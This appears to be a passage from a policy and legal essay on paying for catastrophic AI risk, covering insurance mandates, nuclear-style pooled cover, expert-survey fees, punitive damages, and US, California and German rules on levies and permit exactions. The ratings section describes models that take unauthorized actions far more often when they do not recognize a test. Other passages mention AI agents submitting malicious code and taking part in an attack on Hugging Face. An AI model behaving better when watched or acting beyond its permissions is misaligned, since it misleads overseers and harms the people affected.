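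Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that they could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. But if a widely used model failed, thousands of its customers could claim at once (AI Central's *The coverage gap*). Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital behind all their policies, so a single $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of it.

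Trout argues that developers should be required to insure only against the catastrophes that normal policies exclude, not against everyday accidents, where customers and ordinary liability already put pressure on them. The mandate would encourage developers to form one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. It would forbid a developer to meet the requirement with a subsidiary that insures nobody else, because then the money would never leave the company and nobody outside would check the risk.

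Insurance can also make a company less careful, since somebody else pays for its mistakes. Insurers limit this by making the customer pay part of each loss and by inspecting its practices. Inspection should be easier with a handful of developers than with millions of drivers. However, the coverage now on sale suggests that a mandate could start by requiring hundreds of millions of dollars of insurance per company, which is far too little for disasters so large that developers couldn't pay the damages themselves.

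### Pooled cover after an accident

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant owners buy as much private insurance as they can and promise to share any accident costs above that coverage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current sums.

| Source of money | When owners pay | Amount |
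|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Every year, in premiums | $500 million of cover per site |
| Shared assessments | After an accident that costs more than $500 million | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | If that is still not enough | Up to 5 percent more, or about $750 million in all |
| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the private insurance and shared assessments at $15.5 billion for one accident, and the surcharge brings the total above $16 billion. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million for its private insurance in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the cover. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million of the $140 million in private cover available then.

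The assessments do not depend on how careful an owner has been. But every owner could have to pay for another owner's accident, so they all have a reason to watch one another. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility did not act on warnings from the industry's own inspection body. The inspection body took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive then lost the job.

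Trout would copy much of this for AI. Developers alone would be liable for a catastrophe, and nobody would have to prove they were careless, which would remove many of the arguments over tracing. In return, the law would limit how much they owe. Trout argues that victims would still be better off than they are now if the limit were set well above what developers own and matched by insurance, because bankruptcy already limits what developers can be made to pay.

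The pool would be harder to build for AI because so few companies would share the cost. To raise $15 billion, four developers would each have to promise $3.75 billion, and D's yearly revenue is $1 billion. If C caused a $3 billion accident and its insurer paid the first $500 million, the four companies would split the rest equally, at $625 million each. D would owe as much as C, almost two-thirds of D's yearly revenue, for an accident it had nothing to do with. Charging the company that caused the accident a larger share would be fairer and would reward care.

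The promises might also fail when victims need them. People still need electricity after a nuclear accident, so most plants go on earning money. But after an AI catastrophe, governments might shut down every similar model, and all four developers could lose their income at once. So an AI pool should collect a good part of its money in advance.

### Fees set by a survey of experts

Some losses are too large for any insurer or pool, and the government would face enormous pressure to help the victims. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that it charge developers for this protection. Participation would be compulsory above a threshold of training compute, and developers would pay a fee for every training run. (Part of the revenue would top up private contributions to safety research.)

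The US government has charged for this kind of protection before, but its formula was crude. It set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed number, so an owner could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

Under Trout's plan, a government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters, and a panel of experts, including the developers' own, would estimate how likely each disaster is. The fee would be the probability times the cost, as with any corrective tax.

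The plan depends on getting honest answers, and nobody can check an estimate of a disaster that hasn't happened. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score is

score = ln(share of experts who gave your answer / share the experts predicted would give it)

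where ln is the natural logarithm and the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose the question is whether a training run carries more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. The experts predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. Everyone who said yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47. Those who said no scored below zero, because 75 percent was the prediction and only 60 percent gave that answer. The government pays people according to their scores. (A smaller part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

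This favors honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, and so will expect an honest "yes" to score well. But the argument holds only if each expert believes most of the others are honest too. The method also can't correct a mistake the whole field shares.

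Developers have a reason to lie. If A's employees make up a tenth of the panel and all report a risk of zero, a simple average falls by 10 percent and A saves $1 million on each $10 million fee. Trout suggests making the payments for good scores large enough to outweigh such savings, or ignoring A's answers when setting A's fee. Under the second remedy, A would have a new reason to exaggerate the risks of B and C, which would raise their fees. A panel of mostly independent experts would help more, if the government can find enough of them.

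Collusion is another danger. Trout would fine companies for coordinating their answers, reward whistleblowers and ban private polls of experts shortly before the official one, since respondents could base their predictions on the results. That ban would be hard to enforce because AI researchers discuss the odds of catastrophe in public all the time.

The design also has a gap, because Trout's sample question is about "an AI trained on compute x" and does not mention who trains it. A fee based on the answers would encourage smaller training runs but would not reward a developer for being careful, which is the same flaw Trout finds in the nuclear fees. To fix this, the panel would have to rate each developer separately, and its members would need inside information about each company to do that well.

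### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would use the courts instead. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a form of punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would also pay for having risked the catastrophe.

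Imagine a fault in A's agents that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million break-in and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that A could never pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 million. Since A has only a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay damages for the break-in, a court would have to add $1 billion to those damages, 100 times the victim's loss, to make A take the expected cost of the disaster into account.

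Nobody would have to price every training run in advance, and a court would have a real incident to examine. But some disasters may come without an earlier warning, and Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles such risks badly. Developers might also prevent small, visible failures without reducing the larger danger. Weil answers in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

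Trout also objects that damages on this scale might violate the constitutional right to due process, that juries would have to guess at the probabilities, and that a developer might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Another problem is that a near miss may give nobody grounds to sue, even though it can be just as informative as an incident that causes harm. In the incidents of July 2026, Hugging Face suffered a real attack and could claim for its costs, but the maintainer who refused malicious code from an agent in the British institute's test may have had no loss to claim for.

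In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil combined punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that rise as models become more dangerous. That seems sensible, since an insurance requirement applies even if no near miss reaches a court.

### What a rating could rest on

Officials, insurers and survey panels would all need evidence about each developer. Four kinds are available, and a developer could distort any of them.

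| Evidence | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A model that refuses dangerous requests and stays within its permissions | The model may behave differently in ordinary use |
| Incidents | Few harmful events for the amount of use | A developer that looks less carefully finds fewer |
| Security | Protection of model weights from thieves | It means little for D, which has published its weights |
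| Audits | Following written safety rules | The rules may be weak, and the developer usually pays the auditor |

A regulator could give incidents that outsiders discover much more weight than those a developer promptly reports. The attack on Hugging Face would then count heavily against OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed it first. For a public model like D's, the regulator could replace the security score with a test of how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

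A rating can discourage honesty if it penalizes bad answers too heavily. An insurance lawyer told Help Net Security that an insurer may treat what a company writes on its application as a promise and refuse a claim if it proves false. David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that a safety problem reported inside a company could in some cases let an insurer deny cover to its directors. This might make directors take such reports seriously, but it might also make them prefer not to have them in writing. Refusing a claim also hurts the victims, so a compulsory policy should make the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer.

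Evaluations are the most direct evidence of risk, but some models can recognize when they are being tested. Suppose developers A and B have models that take unauthorized actions in 10 percent of real tasks and unrecognized tests, but in only 1 percent of the tests they recognize. A's model recognizes 80 percent of its tests, so testers record a rate of 2.8 percent. B's recognizes half, so they record 5.5 percent. The models are equally dangerous, yet B would pay more because its model is worse at recognizing tests. Insurers that set premiums by simulation would make the same mistake.

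Testers can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, provided the developer can't edit those records. The charge could also be higher for any model that often recognizes tests, since its good results are weaker evidence of safety. Until testing is more reliable, a rating should depend more on what people can verify directly, such as who can access the weights, whether outside evaluators can see the training process and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release. A narrow range of multipliers, like the EU's, also makes sense while the measurements are this poor.

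### Does paying buy permission?

A developer that pays a higher charge because it is risky may feel entitled to keep taking risks. This worry is reasonable when the extra charge is low. Under the revenue levy, the worst possible rating costs D $660,000, and if D treated that as the full price of publishing a risky model, the rating would have done harm.

In theory, a correctly set corrective tax would answer this objection, because a developer willing to pay for all the expected harm should be free to go ahead. But no government can estimate the harm that well, so the charge should apply only to risks the law allows. Banks work this way. Their rating depends partly on how much loss-absorbing funding they have above the legal minimum, and paying a higher contribution doesn't exempt them from that minimum. A regulator could likewise forbid the release of any model that fails certain tests,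 whatever its developer offers to pay, and use the multiplier to reward improvement among the rest.

### Backstops before share offerings

In October 2026 the economist Jeffrey Sachs, writing in Common Dreams, asked Congress to halt public share offerings by AI companies until it had passed a law on licensing, independent safety tests, liability and financial backstops. A developer would need a federal license to list its shares, along with insurance and compensation funds proportional to the harm it could plausibly cause. Companies already public, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a license for their frontier work.

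Sachs doesn't think money would be enough. Insurance and compensation funds only work if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and no one could pay for a catastrophe, so the license would also let the government stop training or deployment. The argument for acting before a public offering is partly political, because once pension funds own the shares, millions of households have a stake in fast development and may oppose any attempt to slow it.

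Anthropic went ahead the following month and raised $81 billion. OpenAI had already said that it would not list in 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns, though the company had not expected to be ready until 2027 anyway, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*

A share offering is an odd time to require proof that a company can pay, because selling shares makes it better able to do so. Anthropic was closer to being judgment-proof before its listing than after. The rule would also miss a private company like D, which might never sell shares and has the least money to compensate anyone. Requiring the backstop before a company starts a large training run or releases a model's weights would cover D.

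## Legal tests for a charge on AI companies

A court that reviews a charge on AI companies will ask whether it is a tax, a fee or a penalty, and may ignore the name the legislature chose. A tax raises money for public purposes, and payers need not receive anything in return or have caused any problem. A fee pays for something the government does for the payer or because of the payer. A penalty punishes someone for breaking the law.

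Whether a charge counts as a tax, a fee or a penalty affects who may impose it, how many votes it needs and how closely it must relate to the company that pays. Only a legislature can impose a tax, which it can base purely on ability to pay. Agencies can often set fees, but they usually have to tie them to a cost or a benefit. In California, a new tax needs two-thirds of each house of the legislature, while a fee needs only a simple majority. A penalty requires a violation, so the state can't impose one on a developer merely for being risky.

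The same $100 million could fall into any of these categories. If the four developers pay it to cover inspections of their own models, it is probably a fee. If it funds research that anyone can use, it looks more like a tax. If developers must pay it only when they release a model that failed a legally required test, it is a penalty.

A corrective tax can resemble a penalty, since it is meant to change behavior. In 1922, in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture*, the US Supreme Court struck down a federal "tax" that took 10 percent of a company's yearly profits for knowingly employing children, because it worked as a punishment. In 2012, in *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the court upheld as a tax a payment that Congress had called a penalty. People without health insurance owed it, but it usually cost less than insurance, and going without was otherwise lawful. By that reasoning, a $10 million charge on a training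 run with $10 million of expected harm is probably a tax. The $34 billion charge that comes from valuing every American life would be much easier to challenge as a penalty.

### What a federal agency can charge for on its own

A 1952 act lets American agencies charge for the services they provide. The Supreme Court read that power narrowly in two rulings on March 4, 1974.

The first concerned cable television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) expected to spend $1,145,400 a year regulating cable companies and set an annual fee of 30 cents per subscriber to recover all of it. The fee was about half a percent of a typical company's subscription revenue. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974) that the FCC could charge the companies for benefits they received, but not for protecting the public. Some of the work must have helped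 the public, he reasoned, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure, which we refuse to assume."

In the second case, *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power Co* (1974), the commission had billed whole industries. Electric utilities together owed $5 million, split in proportion to their wholesale sales. The commission argued that its regulation had created a healthy economic climate for all of them. Douglas rejected this argument because a fee needs an "identifiable recipient" of a particular service, and some of the companies had had no business before the commission that year. The fee was invalid even though it was only 0.024 percent of the utilities' revenue.

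The Commerce Department's AI center therefore couldn't use the 1952 act to bill the four developers for $100 million of shared research, even though that is only 0.1 percent of their revenue. It could probably charge D for a test that D had requested, but if the test cost $400,000, it could charge no more than that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the act this way to charge for work such as reviewing license applications, according to *Florida Power Light Company v. United States* on OpenJurist.

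Both rulings interpreted the 1952 act and did not decide what the Constitution allows. Justice Thurgood Marshall dismissed the court's distinction between fees and taxes as "metaphysical" and thought Congress could authorize charges on a whole industry if it said so. He agreed with the result in the power case only because he found that Congress had not. Later rulings have largely supported his view.

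### When Congress writes the charge into law

In 1986 Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to make pipeline operators pay for the federal pipeline safety program. The Secretary could base the fees on the length of each pipeline, on the volume it carried multiplied by distance, on revenue, or on a combination of these. The industry's main trade associations preferred length, and the Secretary agreed, charging $23.99 per mile of gas pipeline and $6.41 per mile of hazardous liquid pipeline. Mid-America Pipeline received a bill for $53,023.52 and sued. It argued that the fee was really a tax, and that Congress could let an official set a tax only under much stricter rules.

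In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Company* (1989), the court ruled unanimously against the company. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that it didn't matter whether the charge was a tax, because either way Congress has to give an agency enough guidance for a court to tell whether the agency has followed it. The act specified who would pay, what the money was for and which measures the Secretary could use. It also limited the total to 105 percent of what Congress had appropriated for the program that year. O'Connor read the 1974 rulings as requiring only that Congress say clearly when it wants companies to pay for work that doesn't directly benefit them.

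The pipeline fees are a good model for an AI levy because they paid for research and grants to states as well as inspectors. They also show that the measure used to set a fee can be rough. About a third of commenters objected to charging by pipeline length, partly because length did not reflect what the department spent on enforcement. The Secretary kept length as the measure because it was easy to administer and because a long, narrow pipeline can need at least as much supervision as a short, wide one. The smallest operators paid nothing, since billing them would have cost more than it raised. The U.S. Code's *User fees* still lets the Secretary choose among the same measures.

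Suppose Congress appropriated $100 million for AI testing and research and told the Commerce Department to divide the cost by revenue, training compute or a mix of the two. With the same 105 percent limit, the department could collect up to $105 million, and it could use the half-and-half formula under which D owes $10.5 million. It couldn't add a multiplier for risky developers unless Congress had also listed risk as a basis for dividing the cost.

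### A levy with no fixed rate

Congress can also impose a charge without fixing its amount. American telephone carriers pay into the Universal Service Fund, which makes phone and internet service cheaper for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue, and every carrier pays that percentage of its own expected revenue. In an example from the opinion (text at FindLaw), a carrier that expects $100 million of revenue owes $25 million at a 25 percent rate. The actual rate was 25.2 percent in early 2022. The carriers paid about $8.4 billion in 2024, 84 times the AI safety budget.

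Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress can't let an agency raise money without a numerical limit, and a federal appeals court ruled for it in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumers' Research v. FCC*, the court thought carriers' payments resembled a classic tax because carriers passed them on to customers in general and the benefits went to other people. An AI levy would fit the same description if a developer raised its subscription prices to pay for research.

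The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan called the distinction between taxes and fees "a morass" and again found it irrelevant to how much Congress may delegate. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also collect charges without a numerical limit in the law. Requiring such a limit would oddly allow a law that lets the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but strike down one that sets tight limits in words.

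The act told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for its programs, and the court read this as both a minimum and a maximum. But "sufficient" limits the total only if Congress has also defined the programs. The act did so by naming the people to be helped and requiring the subsidized services to be essential, affordable and already widely used.

An AI act that asked for money "sufficient for AI safety" would be far more vulnerable, because an agency could spend $10 million on that purpose or, following Jones, more than $300 billion. Congress should at least name the dangers to test for and the kind of research to fund, and require that all developers can use the results. These terms could still change over time, since the court did not object to a definition of universal service that evolves with technology.

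The court also accepted the FCC's use of estimates prepared by a private nonprofit owned by an association of carriers, because the FCC can revise them and makes the final decision. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could prepare estimates for an AI levy in the same way, provided that officials had the time and knowledge to disagree with them.

Some legal risk remains. The three dissenters wanted a tax rate or perhaps a cap, so an AI act would be safer with a cap, even though the majority doesn't require one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported the ruling partly because he considered the FCC an executive agency rather than an independent one. John Castle, in *US Supreme Court upholds FCC's Universal Service Fund framework*, suggests this could encourage challenges to charges set by independent agencies. The ruling would have stood without Kavanaugh's vote, but putting the Commerce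 Department in charge would avoid any dispute over the agency's independence. Litigation may also continue after a win. In September 2025, Consumers' Research (2025) again asked the FCC to set the rate at zero, arguing that the court had left some of its objections open.

### California and the lead fee

Proposition 13, which California voters passed in 1978, requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise state taxes. In 1991 the legislature passed, by a simple majority, a charge on companies to fund a program that tests children for lead poisoning and arranges care for them. The amount each company owed depended on its past and present responsibility for lead in the environment, or on its market share. Companies that could show their industry had not contributed to lead contamination were exempt. Sinclair Paint paid $97,825.26 and sued for a refund, arguing that the charge was a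 tax passed with too few votes.

In *Sinclair Paint Co. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1997), Justice Ming Chin wrote that a state's power to protect public health lets it make businesses pay to reduce the harm their products cause, including harm from past sales. He reached this conclusion even though the company had reasonably argued that it received no service for its money and that the act placed no other duty on it. There must be a causal connection between the product and the harm. The total charged must not exceed the reasonable cost of the program, and each company's share must bear a reasonable relationship to the burden it created. Chin added that a large fee also regulates companies, because it discourages dangerous products and encourages research into safer ones.

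*Equilon Enterprises v. St. Bd. of Equalization*, a later case in the California Court of Appeal, tested how accurate the shares had to be. Shell sought a refund of $3.9 million it had paid for 2002, arguing that gasoline's share of the fee should match its share of lead poisoning cases. The court accepted a share based on gasoline's broader role in lead contamination and found no duty to update it as the science improved, according to Midpage's *Equilon Enterprises LLC v. Board*. The state tax department's guide, CDTFA's *Childhood Lead Poisoning Prevention Fee* (2026), likewise requires only a reasonable basis for dividing the fee.

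An AI safety fee would have had a decent chance under these rulings. Nobody can count the attacks each model has assisted, but dividing the fee roughly by use and test results might have satisfied the court that heard Shell's case. Causation would have been harder to prove. A blood test shows that a child has been exposed to lead, whereas the biology trial by Hong and colleagues couldn't establish that AI had helped people at all. The evidence is better for cyberattacks, since investigators have traced at least one to a particular company's agents.

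Business groups tried to overturn the ruling in 2000 with Proposition 37, which would have reclassified many such fees as taxes, as the California Budget Center's *Taxes vs. Fees* (2000) explains. Voters rejected it, but in 2010 they passed Proposition 26, which did much the same. The lead fee stayed in place because it was already law, but new fees of that kind became much harder to pass.

### An AI safety fee in California today

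Article XIII A of the California Constitution defines a tax as "any levy, charge, or exaction of any kind imposed by the State", with five exceptions. An AI safety fee therefore counts as a tax unless the state shows that it fits one of them.

| Exception | What it could cover for AI |
|---|---|
| A benefit or privilege that only the payer receives | A license to release a model, priced at no more than the cost of granting it |
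| A service or product that only the payer receives | A test that a developer requests |
| The reasonable costs of licenses, investigations, inspections, audits and their enforcement | Most of a testing agency's work |
| The use, rental or purchase of state property | Time on a computing cluster owned by the state |
| Fines and penalties for breaking the law | Money from a developer that has broken a safety rule |

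In the $100 million program sketched earlier, the third exception could cover staff, computing, offices and incident reporting, a total of $80 million, if the staff spend their time inspecting models and investigating incidents. The law would also have to give them those duties, because "inspection" poorly describes tests that a developer can refuse.

The other $20 million, for research grants, doesn't fit any exception. The state could argue that inspectors need research on better tests, and a court might allow a small amount for that. General alignment research, which any developer in the world could use, probably wouldn't qualify. Money for hospitals to repair their software fails for the same reason, although the lead program did something similar for children.

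The state must then prove that the fee, more likely than not, raises no more than the reasonable cost of the activity it funds. In the Sinclair case, Chin had put the burden of proof on the company challenging the fee. Because the state now bears that burden, an AI agency would have to keep good records of staff hours and computing from its first day. If it collected $80 million and spent $65 million, developers could reasonably object that the fee was too high.

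Finally, the state has to justify how it divides the charge. Each company's share must bear "a fair or reasonable relationship" to the burden it places on the agency or the benefit it receives. Revenue is the weakest basis for this. If inspecting each developer costs $20 million, A would pay $40 million, twice the cost of its own oversight, and D would pay $800,000, 4 percent of the cost of its own. The state could defend using compute if larger training runs take longer to test. Inspection hours would be better still, and would let the state charge a risky developer more because it needs more supervision. But the test makes no allowance for ability to pay, so D could owe 2 percent of its revenue. If legislators thought that too harsh, the safest solution would be for the state to cover part of D's share from its general budget instead of adding it to A's bill.

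The test is strict, but a fee can pass it. In *California Building Industry Association v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2018), builders challenged the state's fees for water permits, and the California Supreme Court upheld them under the same article. An AI fee that covered only inspections would have a similar defense.

The legislature could cover the rest with a tax, which would need 54 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and 27 of the 40 in the Senate. It could then fund alignment research without showing that any developer had caused anything. A corrective tax on expected harm would need the same vote, because it would charge developers for the harm rather than for the cost of inspections.

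Voters added another restriction in November 2026. Proposition 42 bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. California Political Review's *The Billionaire Tax Failed in California, and Voters Protected Your Retirement* (2026), which welcomed the result, says the measure also prohibits certain taxes on owning personal property and certain retroactive taxes. Proposition 42 appears to allow a tax on a developer's annual revenue, but it might block a new tax on models trained years ago. Such a tax would, like the charge Sinclair Paint owed, apply to past conduct.

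### Federal limits on state charges

A charge that a state's own constitution allows must also satisfy the federal constitution. Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), a state may tax a company's interstate business if that business has a substantial connection to the state and the tax applies only to a fair portion of the business. The tax must also treat interstate business no worse than local business and be fairly related to what the state provides. Since *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), a company can have a substantial connection to a state without having an office there.

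Getting the portion right is the difficult part. If New York charged 0.1 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, A would owe $50 million. If all 50 states did the same, A would owe $2.5 billion, or 5 percent of its revenue, while a developer that sold only in New York would still owe 0.1 percent. A court would probably strike down such a charge. New York should count only revenue or use within the state, which is another reason to settle the measure that the RAISE Act leaves open.

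Congress could also stop states from charging AI companies at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. It exempted some laws, mainly those that helped companies deploy AI or applied equally to other technology. Even these could impose a fee or bond only if it was "reasonable and cost-based" and treated AI like other systems that do comparable work.

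The equal-treatment requirement is harder to meet than the cost requirement. New York's assessment recovers the state's expenses, so it might well count as reasonable and cost-based. But the bill would have blocked it anyway, because it applies only to AI developers and pays for duties that apply only to them. A levy for safety research would have failed the cost requirement as well. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium, which never became law.

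In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considers too burdensome, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft was to exempt state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and the state's own use of AI, but there was no similar exemption for fees. An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, and New York still plans to begin charging in January 2027.

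The task force would need a legal ground for each challenge. The judges who struck down New York's climate superfund relied heavily on the Clean Air Act, a detailed federal law with its own system for controlling emissions. Most federal AI safety commitments are voluntary, so the same argument is weaker against an AI charge. The argument would be stronger if Congress passed a detailed law like the one Amodei proposes.

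The effect on state charges would then depend largely on the federal law's wording. If Congress abolished New York's requirement to publish safety plans, the state would no longer need officials to read them, and a cost-recovery fee would have almost no costs to cover. A general state tax on AI revenue might survive a law that overrode only "regulation". The 2025 bill listed taxes and fees among the requirements that a state could not impose on AI alone, so its drafters seem to have anticipated this possibility.

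### Germany's test for special levies

German courts examine why a particular group should pay instead of taxpayers in general, a question American courts mostly leave to legislators. Germany's constitution divides tax revenue between the federal and state governments and puts spending under parliament's control. A levy paid into a separate fund bypasses both arrangements, so the Federal Constitutional Court allows one only as an exception. The court set out its main conditions in a 1980 ruling on a levy that made employers help pay for vocational training. The companies charged must form a distinct group, the group must have a special responsibility for the levy's purpose, and the money must be spent mainly in the group's interest.

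Frontier developers should meet the first condition. Parliament can't invent a group just to impose a levy on it, but the EU's AI Act already places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The group's members don't have to be alike in every way. In 2014 the court upheld a levy that supports German films and is paid by cinemas, video companies and others. D publishes its weights and could argue that this makes its interests different from A's, but both train models that could cause the same kinds of harm.

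AI developers' special responsibility is easier to show for some uses of a levy than for others. Developers have a much closer connection than the public to whether their models obey instructions or help attackers. Their connection to old hospital software is weaker, since criminals were attacking it long before language models existed. In 1994 the court struck down a surcharge on electricity bills that subsidized German coal, because a secure energy supply concerned the whole public, not electricity customers in particular. A levy on AI developers for national cyber defense would be open to the same objection.

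A levy can meet the third condition even if people outside the group also benefit. In 2009 the court upheld a levy that makes banks, insurers and other financial companies pay for their regulator, partly because good supervision maintains confidence in the whole industry. The US Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument, about economic climate, in 1974. The 2009 reasoning should also apply to AI testing, since customers are more likely to trust a model that an independent agency has examined. Shared research should also qualify if all the developers can use it. In the earlier example of such research, each developer gains more than it would pay under equal shares.

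But the court checks whether the promised benefit is real. Also in 2009, it struck down a levy on farm and food businesses that paid for joint advertising of German produce, because the advertising no longer benefited them enough to justify the cost. Parliament must review special levies periodically for this reason. If the research program produced nothing that C or D could use, they could cite that ruling.

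Compensation would be the hardest purpose to defend. Germany made waste exporters pay into a fund for bringing back waste that others had shipped abroad illegally. The court struck down this charge in 2005 because exporters who obeyed the law had no special responsibility for those who didn't. Charging A for the victims of a model whose maker has gone bankrupt looks very similar. Parliament might do better with a compulsory insurance pool that also covers A's own liability, because A would then be paying partly for its own protection.

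The table below compares the tests for three uses of the money. It assumes that a state charge covers only business connected with that state.

| Test | Link it demands | Regulator's costs | General safety research | Compensation for victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fee act of 1952, as the Supreme Court read it in 1974 | A specific service that benefits the payer | Only for services such as a requested test | No | No |
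| A specific act of Congress, under the 1989 and 2025 rulings | Clear limits on who pays and what the money is for | Yes | Yes, if the act defines the research | Yes, if the act defines who qualifies |
| California's rule in the Sinclair case (1997) | A causal connection to harm, and a share that reasonably reflects it | Yes | Perhaps, if it reduces harm from the payers' products | Probably, at least for services such as medical care |
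| California since 2010, by simple majority | One of five exceptions, and a share that reflects the payer's burden or benefit | Yes, for inspections, audits and enforcement | No | No |
| California since 2010, as a tax with a two-thirds vote | No link to harm or benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The 2025 moratorium bill, which never became law | Reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable systems without AI | No, if only AI companies pay | No | No |
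| German special levy | A distinct group, special responsibility and spending that mainly serves the group | Probably | Probably, if all the payers can use the results | Probably not, for harm from other companies' models |

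## Safety contributions as a condition of building a data center

A developer can train a model almost anywhere, but it needs a data center, and whoever builds one usually needs permission from a local authority. Suppose a county allows developer A to build a 100-megawatt data center on condition that A pays $5 million toward AI safety research. Lawyers call this an exaction, which is money, land or work that an authority demands in return for permission to build. The county's demand can be judged against decades of American and British court decisions on what an authority may ask of someone who needs a permit.

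The permit might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to A, so A would probably pay the $5 million rather than lose a year arguing. Courts distrust exactions for this reason.

### What an American authority may demand

James and Marilyn Nollan wanted to replace a small bungalow on a California beach with a three-bedroom house. The state's coastal commission would allow it only if they let the public walk across their part of the beach, which lay between two public beaches. The commission argued that the new house would help block the view of the ocean and discourage visitors. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the couple. A permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the government's reason for restricting the building, meaning it must serve a purpose that would have justified refusing the permit. Letting people walk along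 the sand doesn't help someone on the road see the water. California could still create a continuous public beach, but it had to pay for the land rights instead of making coastal residents alone provide them.

The second requirement, set in *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), is "rough proportionality" between the demand and the project's effects. Florence Dolan wanted to nearly double the size of her plumbing and electric supply store in Tigard, Oregon, and pave a parking lot. The city wanted about a tenth of her land for a public greenway along a creek and a path for cyclists and pedestrians. Both demands had a nexus, since paving increases flooding and a bigger store attracts more traffic. But the court held that the city also had to make an individual finding that its demand matched the project's effects in nature and extent. The city had never explained why flood control needed a public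 greenway instead of a private one, and it had found only that the path "could offset" some traffic. An authority doesn't need a precise calculation, but it has to attempt an estimate.

Both cases involved land, but *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended the two requirements to money. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land near Orlando, Florida, and offered to protect about 11 more from development. The water district told him to shrink the project to one acre or pay for work on public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The court ruled, again by five to four, that a demand for money must pass the same tests, even if the authority refuses the permit. It also called making landowners bear the costs they impose on others "a hallmark of responsible land-use policy", so an authority can charge for such costs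 if it can show what they are.

The county's demand for $5 million probably fails at the first step. If the county refused the permit because A's model might be dangerous, A could build in the next county and train the same model there. Refusing wouldn't reduce the danger, so the county would struggle to explain why its power over buildings entitles it to money for research.

Under *Koontz*, however, an applicant who has at least one lawful way to get the permit has no constitutional complaint about the other options. The county could therefore let A choose between paying $8 million for road and drainage work that its building makes necessary and paying $5 million for AI safety. A would presumably choose the cheaper option, leaving residents with the traffic and flooding.

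### Charging every builder by formula

*Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) largely prevents a county from avoiding these tests by writing the contribution into a local law that applies to every data center. El Dorado County, California, charged George Sheetz $23,420 for road improvements when he applied to put a small prefabricated house on his land. The amount came from a schedule adopted by the county's elected board, and California's courts held that the tests did not apply to fees set by legislation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Its opinion gives the example of a planning commission that grants a permit only if the owner hosts the commission's holiday party in her backyard or pays for it at a pub, which would be extortion whether officials or legislators demanded it.

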